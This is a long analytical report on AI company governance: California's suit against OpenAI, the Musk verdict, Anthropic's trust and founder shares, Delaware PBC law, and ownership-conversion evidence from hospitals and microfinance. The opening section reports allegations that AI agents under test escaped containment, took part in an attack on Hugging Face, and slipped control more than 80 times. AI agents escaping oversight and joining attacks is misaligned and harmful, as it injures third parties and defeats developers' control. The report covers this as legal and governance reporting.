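Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation,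 answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state counts about 700 agents in the attack. The state also claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

OpenAI disputes the state's presentation of the case more than the attack itself. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

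The state's two legal claims are unfair business practices and public nuisance. Neither is a claim that the Foundation's directors betrayed a charity, so a victory for California would not by itself establish that they did. But if the state proves that OpenAI knowingly put growth ahead of security, it will be hard to argue that the directors considered only the mission, as the charter requires. And if OpenAI withheld information, the regular meetings in the 2025 agreement were a much less effective way to get it than a subpoena.

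The accident also showed that the safety committee's best-known power, blocking a release, does not prevent a model from causing harm during testing. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have insisted on better isolation, but only if it had known that the test environment was weak.

California wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants any profits from the alleged violations. The fines may be small by comparison. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement as a separate violation.

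### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Those who hold property in a charitable trust must use it for the particular charitable purpose for which it was given. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos.

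OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

The jury in Oakland, California, never ruled on these arguments. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence, then took less than two hours to decide on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, so his claims had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not learn of it, until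 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the profit caps.

The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", but the jury rejected only what Musk said about the dates. The verdict leaves open whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI breached it.

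Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The court does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge thought Musk would struggle on appeal, because when the limitations period began is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk had asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure.

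The result suggests that donors to smaller groups who believe a charity's move into a company breaks a promise should object when the company is set up, not wait to see whether it becomes valuable. The attorneys general are in a better position than donors to act later. California's agreement not to oppose the 2025 restructuring depends on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and the state reserved all its other rights.

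### A listed company under a charity's control

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares. It had not decided when to go ahead and said in its announcement, quoted in Gizmodo's *We Expect It to Leak, So We’re Just Announcing It*, that "it may be a while". PitchBook (2026) reports that advisers later gave management a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for $1 trillion. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. As of mid-July, OpenAI had not committed to a date.

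A stock market listing would give the Foundation an easy way to sell shares to fund grants. At a $1 trillion valuation, its stake would be worth $260 billion if new shares had not diluted it. The listing would also bring in thousands of investors who may not realise that a charity chooses OpenAI's directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warn that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. Both belong to a coalition that has asked the US securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it lists.

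What worries investors might be good for the mission, because a Foundation with no ordinary shares would lose nothing when its committee delayed a profitable model. But it would have given up the votes that make it hard for other shareholders to remove directors. Selling part of the stake and spreading the money across other investments would be a reasonable compromise, and would also protect the Foundation's grants if OpenAI failed.

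### Did the charity lose its mission?

Those who think so can point out that the nonprofit was founded to build AGI safely and is now mainly a grantmaker. Molo told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He answered the argument that the Foundation is rich by saying that a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind.

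The analogy assumes that the business would have been worth as much without outside investors, which is very unlikely. No charity had raised money on the scale that training frontier models now requires. The Foundation has committed $25 billion, about a fifth of what its stake was worth in October 2025, to work on health and on making society resilient to AI. Even Not For Private Gain, which says the restructuring is contrary to the mission, calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan.

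But money is a weak answer to the complaint about control. The nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that AGI goes well for everyone, and a large grant budget cannot do that if the company building AGI ignores the Foundation. Some grants could also bring the Foundation into conflict with the company, since good safety research might find expensive faults in OpenAI's models.

On paper, the Foundation has enough power to protect the mission, because it can choose the company's directors, refuse a sale and stop a release. The weakness is that nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and in the first year the Foundation added only the one separate director the agreements required. The directors could fix this without a court or an attorney general. If four of the nine left the company's board, six of the 11 would serve only the Foundation.

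## Can a for-profit company be legally bound to a safety mission?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the business. Most public benefit corporations have no charity controlling them, and no public official is responsible for enforcing their purpose. Delaware leaves enforcement to shareholders. A company can add stricter commitments to its charter, as Anthropic has done, but those commitments can be weakened by anyone with the power to amend the charter.

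### What Delaware law enforces

Under the Delaware Code, shareholders who think a PBC's directors have failed to balance profit against the public benefit can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 million, shareholders would need to hold $10 million in shares.

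Even a successful suit would probably lead to a court order rather than damages. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for mistakes made in good faith, and a failure to balance profit and mission normally counts as such a mistake unless the director had a conflict of interest.

Shareholders are also poorly suited to enforcing a safety mission. They lose money when a company delays a product, so they have more reason to sue over too much caution than too little. In *Drakes Landing*, the first Delaware ruling on these duties, the plaintiffs wanted better financial terms, not more help for students. A safety-focused charity could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of shares in a listed PBC, but it would normally have to own them before the decision it wanted to challenge.

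The people whom the public benefit is supposed to help cannot sue over how directors balance it against profit, because directors owe them no duty. This limit is practical, because if a company promises to benefit humanity, everyone alive is a beneficiary. Without it, one person could sue because the company released a model too early, and another because a delay held up a medical discovery. The courts would end up running the company. People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary law, but only after the harm.

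A PBC must report to its shareholders every two years on the board's objectives, the standards used to measure progress, the facts about that progress and an assessment of success. The board chooses the standards, and no outsider has to check the report unless the charter requires it. A frontier developer can release several generations of models between two reports.

To end PBC status, the board must propose a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, down from two-thirds before 2020. This can take little effort. xAI, which Elon Musk controlled, dropped its benefit status under Nevada's similar law in May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose was pending. xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation, so even people who followed the company closely could have missed the change.

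### Who sits on Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its founders wanted someone other than investors to oversee that purpose, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which earns nothing and has no vote on general matters but lets the trust elect and remove most of the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the number at four of seven and notes that one of the four seats needs additional approval.

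The trust has places for five people, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
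- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

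The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

None of Anthropic's current trustees is an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano was an original trustee, but he has left and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Bernanke, another trustee, ran the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis, which is relevant experience for making decisions under pressure. But a trustee who cannot judge a safety test has to rely on someone who can, and that person may well work for Anthropic.

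Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about some major steps, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by the lawyers who designed the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object, but does not let them veto the step. Releasing a model to customers does not clearly require notice.

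### The founders' share

Just before the listing, Anthropic issued one Class F share to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. The share has no right to profits, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage. Holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy, have the other 49.9%.

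Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders control the Class F vote. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F vote splits in the same proportion as the Class A vote. Suppose three founders support a resolution, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A shareholders back it by 60 to 40. The founders' 50.1% then also splits 60 to 40, and the resolution passes. Public investors therefore have the deciding vote only when the founders cannot form a majority.

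The share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Anthropic's board then divides into three groups with three-year terms. A hostile buyer would need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors whom shareholders elect, and the trust's majority would still be in place after that.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them about $4 billion. They can do so without losing control, because the Class F vote doesn't depend on how many other shares they own.

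The Class F share protects the founders' judgement from investors, but it does not require them to put safety first. Mark Zuckerberg also has founder control at Meta, an ordinary company, through shares with extra votes.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors remove the trustees. When loops read the charter in October 2026, it contained no such power. It also required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that the switch was in the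 trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Fried and Reiter think investors had good reason to want a way to remove the trustees who guard a company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states responded by selling pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Fried and Reiter argue that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. The power to remove bad trustees is a sensible precaution, but investors could also use it against trustees who were doing their job.

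The listing seems to have moved this power towards insiders. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and vote only on limited matters. The founders therefore cannot abolish the trust alone, even though they hold a majority of the general vote.

### A dispute over a release

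Suppose Anthropic has finished training a powerful model, and the trustees want six more months of tests. The founders want to release it now because they expect a rival to release something similar. The investors agree with the founders.

The trustees cannot order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the company and try to persuade the four directors they elected, but those directors owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trustees, and may decide the model is safe enough.

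If the four directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three. Under Delaware law, a board can overrule the company's executives and dismiss a chief executive who refuses to comply. But the table shows that the margin is only one vote if the other three all oppose the delay.

| The trust's four seats | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filled, and all four directors agree | 4 | 3 | Delay |
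| One vacant, and the other three directors agree | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, under the charter in force before the listing |
| All filled, but one director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |

One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not appointed a replacement. By leaving the seat empty, they gave up their majority for more than four months. During that time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken a tie in any vote where he had no conflict of interest.

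If one of the trust's directors sided with the founders, the trustees could remove and replace that director. This is their strongest power, but they might need weeks to find a suitable person, and the additional approval required for one seat could slow them further.

The founders could not use the Class F share to remove the trust's directors. They could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, or they could threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to a safety delay, since many joined because of its mission. But they would also weigh the views of trustees they may never have met against those of the founders they work for.

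The investors would have fewer options. Amazon and Google are among the largest outside shareholders, with 14.6% and 13.4%, but they own Class N shares, which have no general vote. Class A shareholders could sue if they owned enough stock. The directors would then have to show they had considered the shareholders' financial interests alongside the public benefit, and *Drakes Landing* suggests that a Delaware court would defer to the directors.

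Some investors also supply Anthropic with chips and computing power, and their contracts set conditions on its financing. These contracts could give a supplier more influence than votes would. Zinner stresses that there is no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the delay cost it 5% of revenue for two quarters, it would lose about $1.7 billion, much less than the $117 billion it kept from its share sales, so it could afford to wait. The founders' strongest argument would be that Anthropic could fall behind. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up its own AI research, and the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

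Four directors could therefore probably sustain a delay of a few weeks. But a six-month delay would give the founders time to win over one director or the employees, so the trustees would need more than a legal majority to sustain it.

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on a dangerous release. OpenAI's rules are clearer because they give the Foundation's safety committee written power to stop such a release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees form a separate body.

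### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares?

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its public offering and a $26 billion private share sale to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC together raised nearly $120 billion. The private buyers all received Class N shares.

Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director and common shareholders elected two. The general vote now fills all three seats, and the founders control that vote. Anthropic's investors lost their guaranteed right to elect a director just as the company raised a very large amount of new money from them. They still bought the shares, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

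The listing also greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue over the public benefit. In a private company, that takes a 2% stake, which would have cost about $28 billion at Anthropic's offer-price valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Now $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. Small investors who care about safety could reach that amount together, though they would face the same deferential courts.

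Federal securities law probably gives outsiders a better way to hold Anthropic to what it says. If a listed company misleads investors about something important, those who lose money as a result can sue without owning 2% of the company, and the securities regulator can also act. Anthropic therefore has a stronger legal reason to describe its safety work accurately than to do more of it.

Before October, the public knew little about the trust's powers, and loops had complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might restrict whom the trust could appoint. In the S-1, Anthropic at least had to explain its structure to investors, and errors in that document have legal consequences.

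A stock market listing adds a pressure that the voting rules cannot block. Employees can see the value of their shares every day, and a safety delay that lowers the share price makes them poorer and makes it harder for the company to recruit with stock.

### Other ways to bind a company

Anthropic combines an outside trust with a founder share. Other organisations have used independent directors, limits on what investors can earn, or ownership by a foundation.

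| Device | Who holds the power | Who can end it | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC duty to balance | Directors, with shareholders able to sue | The board and a majority of voting shares | Directors won the first Delaware case |
| Anthropic's trust | Up to five trustees | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | It has elected directors, but there is no public case of it stopping a decision |
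| Anthropic's founder share | Any four of seven founders | It expires when too few founders remain | Too new for a serious test |
| Apollo's mission seats | One independent director out of three at the launch | Apollo has not said | No known dispute |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Nobody day to day, since the limit was in the investment terms | OpenAI, in a restructuring that two attorneys general reviewed | OpenAI removed it before it is known to have limited anyone's profit |
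| OpenAI Foundation's control | The Foundation's board | The Foundation, after notice to California | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back |

Founder shares are the easiest arrangement to get investors to accept. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures suggest that investors will accept little control if they expect to make money, even if the higher returns only mean that founders of very promising companies can insist on better terms.

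A founder share protects the mission only as well as the founders do, and it normally ends with them. An outside trust can last longer, but its members know less about the company. Foundation ownership also lasts, and it gives the foundation its own money, as at Carlsberg. The OpenAI Foundation, however, has a large financial interest in the company it is meant to restrain.

Anthropic does not cap returns. Instead, its Public Benefit Fund holds about 5% of the company in Class N stock, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund gives public causes a share of any success, but its shares have no general vote, so the fund cannot use them to make the company more careful.

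### Do formal powers matter?

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), argues for scepticism about whether these structures protect the public. Outside guardians may have the formal votes while founders, investors or suppliers control the money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. Even guardians who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's experience in 2023 fits this argument well.

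Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from incompetence. A director may approve an unsafe model because delay would cost money, or because nobody recognised the danger. Disinterested outsiders help with conflicts of interest, but they often know less than the founders and may be worse at spotting technical problems. In October, the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made a career in AI, though Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products. They would need independent technical advice to challenge the founders effectively.

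A profit cap limits what investors earn on their shares, but not the other benefits of investing. A technology company may invest in an AI developer to sell it chips or get early access to its models. Weiss adds that caps make investors less willing to give up money now for larger gains later, which careful safety work can require. Suppose an investor can choose between a certain $100 million and an even chance of $400 million or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $200 million on average. With a $100 million cap, it is worth $50 million, so the investor takes the certain sum.

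This reasoning can also support caps. If the gamble is to rush a dangerous model to market in the hope of dominating the industry, society should want investors to turn it down. Whether a cap helps depends on whether the cautious choice also has the safer financial return.

Weiss thinks unusual structures may also drive away the money and talent that responsible developers need. Anthropic's listing is strong evidence that this isn't true of the most successful companies. A start-up with no revenue has much less bargaining power, and its investors may refuse to let five people they don't know choose most of the board.

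Defenders of the trust can argue that it protects directors who already care about safety, even if it cannot force unwilling directors to care. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trustees as independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. Directors they elect can vote for two more months of testing without worrying that investors will replace them at the next annual meeting. In an ordinary company, a director who cost the shareholders a billion dollars would not have that protection.

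This defence is convincing for the trust but weaker for PBC status. As Weiss notes, courts rarely second-guess directors of ordinary companies who can connect safety to long-term profit, and shareholders of Silicon Valley start-ups rarely sue. Directors are much more likely to lose their seats than to lose a lawsuit, so control over appointments is the more valuable protection. That control helps only if the trustees appoint people willing to accept a delay and keep all four seats filled.

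A legislature could go further by requiring every frontier developer to have a board committee with the power to stop a release. Founders and shareholders could not vote to abolish the committee, and a cautious company would know that its rivals had to have one too. The law would still have to specify who appoints the members and what the company must tell them. If the chief executive decided both, the committee would probably be less independent than Anthropic's trust.

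## What do hospitals, care homes and microfinance show about ownership and drift?

Apollo Research, Luthien and Elicit all moved their work from a nonprofit to a company, two of them in 2026. Three recent cases can't show whether a change of owner changes the work. Hospitals, nursing homes and microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, offer much more evidence. In each field, many nonprofits and many companies do the same job. Researchers can compare the years before and after a conversion, and they can measure deaths, bedsores and loan sizes.

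In American healthcare, nonprofits and for-profits compete directly. About four in five hospitals are nonprofit or government-run, according to *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025). In *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*, Cutler and Horwitz count 330 conversions between 1970 and 1995, or about 7% of the hospitals that could have converted.

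### Nursing homes and their owners

The best-known comparison of nonprofit and for-profit ownership is a 2009 review by Comondore and colleagues, which pooled 82 studies of nursing homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports that nonprofit homes in the review had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and that their residents had about 9% fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get when they aren't moved often enough. Nonprofits also did slightly better on inspections and the use of physical restraints, but those differences could have been due to chance. Every statistically significant measure favoured nonprofits in 40 of the 82 studies and for-profits in only three.

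The weakness of such a review is that the homes may differ in ways other than ownership. If companies take in frailer residents, their homes will have more pressure ulcers even with equally good care. Two American studies that Ronald and colleagues describe addressed this by using the distance between people and nearby homes. People tend to choose a home near them, and whether the nearest one is a nonprofit has little to do with how ill they are. Across almost 14,000 homes, both studies found that residents of for-profit homes went to hospital more often, and one also found that they had more pain and moved less well. These results make it more likely that ownership itself was part of the cause.

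The quality gap between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes varies by country. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) compared all 10,168 German homes using official quality audits. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories but charged about 10% less, so some families may have paid less for lower-quality care. A Swedish study, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Both studies compare homes at one point in time and cannot rule out that differences between residents affected the results.

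Sweden may be different because most of its homes are public. Ronald and colleagues note that for-profit homes tend to be better in regions where public and nonprofit homes dominate. Some nonprofits start to put revenue ahead of care where companies dominate. A nonprofit's behaviour therefore depends partly on its competitors, and a nonprofit AI evaluator that bids against companies for contracts could face similar pressure.

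Companies also differ. Private equity firms buy businesses, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 4.2 million patients on short stays in American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Their data cover about 12,400 homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought in 128 deals.

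After a purchase, a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes had begun to admit healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using how far patients lived from the homes, and found an increase of 11%. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

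Gupta and colleagues could not fully account for how buyers chose homes, so other homes might have suffered less. Every home in the study was already for-profit, so the result is evidence that two owners with the same legal form can treat patients very differently, but not that nonprofits are better than companies. Supporters of an AI safety company should probably ask who its investors are and when they expect their money back, as well as whether it is a PBC.

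### Why compare an organisation with itself?

A recent survey of nurses, *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, found that 71% of those in for-profit hospitals thought staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% in nonprofits. But the for-profit hospitals were also less likely to be large, to be rural or to train doctors, and these differences could explain some of the gap.

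When a hospital converts, its building, its town and most of the people it serves stay the same, so researchers can compare the hospital before and after. They can then subtract the change at similar hospitals that did not convert, which removes the effect of new drugs or a recession. They can also check whether the hospital was already getting worse, since many hospitals convert when they are short of money. The estimate can still be biased, because whatever led the board to sell may also affect patients later.

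Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, studied changes in hospital ownership using 73,503 admissions of older Americans between 1984 and 1995. Of the 3,645 hospitals in the sample, 133 changed from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership. One to two years after conversion, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was 9 percentage points higher than it had been five or more years before conversion. By the third year, it was back to its old level.

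Staffing followed a similar course, as the new owners cut jobs and pay sharply, then partly reversed the cuts. Picone and colleagues suggest that managers first pursued profit and relented once they saw the results. To test whether any change of ownership disrupts a hospital for a while, the researchers also looked at 81 hospitals that moved away from for-profit ownership, and found no similar rise in deaths.

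The estimate is very imprecise because the sample had only 2,592 admissions to the hospitals that became for-profit, spread over all the years before and after the change. The 95% confidence interval for the 9-point increase runs from about 2 to 17 points, and the increases in deaths within 30 days and six months could have been due to chance. In a second version of the analysis, which compared hospitals within the same area, a 5-point increase lasted beyond the third year.

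A larger and later study, Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), found no such harm. It compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) gives the figures. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others. Death rates hardly changed in either group. The difference between them was 0.2 points in favour of the converted hospitals, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points better to 0.2 points worse. The share of patients who were poor, Black or Hispanic did not clearly change.

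Joynt and colleagues also found no sign that conversion improved care, although for-profit hospitals often argue that new money will do so. Patients fared about the same after conversion, even though it made the owners better off.

This study is better evidence on patient safety than the older one because it covers 1.8 million patients at the converted hospitals, but it is less complete on mission drift. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out that the data came from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and that there was no reliable measure of charity care. When a for-profit company bought the Detroit Medical Center in 2010, critics mainly feared that it would stop treating people without insurance. Joynt and colleagues could not rule out that converted hospitals did this.

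Both studies may be right about their own periods. Joynt and colleagues note that the earlier conversions happened before the government published hospitals' quality scores and before strong consumer groups monitored hospitals. Perhaps public scores made it harder for new owners to save money in ways that harmed patients. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits contract-failure theory, in which owners cut the quality that buyers can't see.

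### Newer evidence on what hospitals stop doing

*The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* examined births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. After private equity firms bought hospitals, former nonprofits' share of their region's Medicaid births fell by 15%, compared with 6% for hospitals that were already for-profit. This change in whom hospitals serve looks more like mission drift than anything in the mortality figures, because the larger fall at former nonprofits suggests that they had more of a mission to give up. But the evidence comes from a comparison of subgroups, and private equity firms may behave differently from other buyers.

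A buyer with a mission can also bring a hospital closer to that mission. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) compared American hospitals that Catholic systems bought with hospitals that nobody bought, using data from 2009 to 2022. The Catholic purchases made a hospital about 4 percentage points more likely to offer charity care and 10 points more likely to have chaplains. Yet Catholic buyers cut costs and jobs about as much as other buyers did. The charity care finding is also limited, because the study measured only whether a hospital offered such care, not how many people received it.

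*Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* gives reason to be cautious about self-reported measures of quality. The study covered 429 home nursing agencies that changed hands between 2016 and 2019. Three years later, their official quality ratings had risen by almost half a star, but the improvement came from measures that the agencies reported themselves. Their patients went to hospital and to emergency departments as often as before, which suggests that the new owners may have become better at filling in the forms. Only 60 of the agencies went from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit, so the result is mostly about changes of owner in general.

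### When does a bigger loan mean drift?

Microfinance has seen the most debate about mission drift. Many lenders began as charities in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later became banks with shareholders. When the Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public in 2007, a few people made about $450 million, and critics asked whether lenders like it still served the poor.

Researchers seldom know how poor each borrower is, so they use average loan size as a proxy, since poorer people usually borrow less. A small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one, so a lender that wants more profit has a reason to look for richer customers.

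Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, put this into an equation. Leaving out deposits and the risk that borrowers don't repay, it comes to

average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ interest margin

The interest margin is the rate the lender charges minus the rate it pays for its own money. Suppose the margin is 20%, each client costs $60 a year to serve, and the lender makes $20 of profit on each. The average loan must then be $400 (80 ÷ 0.2). If the lender wants $40 of profit per client, the average must rise to $500. But if it also cuts its cost per client to $40, the average can go back to $400. Seeking more profit therefore pushes a lender towards richer clients, but cutting costs can let it keep serving poorer ones.

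Mersland and Strøm tested for mission drift in 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agency reports for 1998 to 2008. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per client made larger loans, and costs mattered more. Across the industry, however, the average loan did not grow, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lending to groups and in rural areas increased, which also counts against drift. But fewer lenders said they gave preference to women, which suggests some drift.

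Their sample consists of lenders that had asked for a rating, mostly to attract outside money. The rating reports commonly covered only four years of a lender's history, and never more than six. Their analysis did not separate out the lenders that had converted from charities to companies, and they called for a study of those lenders.

*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) examines 66 microfinance lenders that converted from charities to companies between 1992 and 2011. It uses data from each lender's years as a charity to predict how the lender would have developed without converting, and compares the prediction with what happened. The interest that clients paid fell from 39.5% to 33.6% of the amount lent. Rates were already falling, but the paper attributes 3.9 percentage points of the drop to conversion. Operating costs also fell, and many of the lenders began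 to provide savings accounts, which charities are usually not allowed to offer.

Cheaper loans and a safe place for savings benefit poor people. But the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, with much of the increase in the year of conversion and the year after. The rise remains after adjusting for national income.

The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The prediction depends on a statistical model, and the loan figures are a before-and-after comparison with no model. Earlier studies that D'Espallier and colleagues review did have comparison groups. One matched 25 converted lenders with 25 that stayed charities, and another matched 68 with 68. Both found larger loans at the converted lenders, and the first also found a smaller share of women among their clients. The rise in loan size is therefore probably a real effect of conversion, but it is much less clear that it means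 drift.

The table shows an invented example in which two lenders start out the same and later report the same average loan.

| | Poor clients, borrowing $200 each | Better-off clients, borrowing $1,400 each | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lender at the start | 1,200 | 0 | $200 |
| A lender that adds richer clients | 1,200 | 600 | $600 |
| A lender that replaces poor clients with richer ones | 800 | 400 | $600 |

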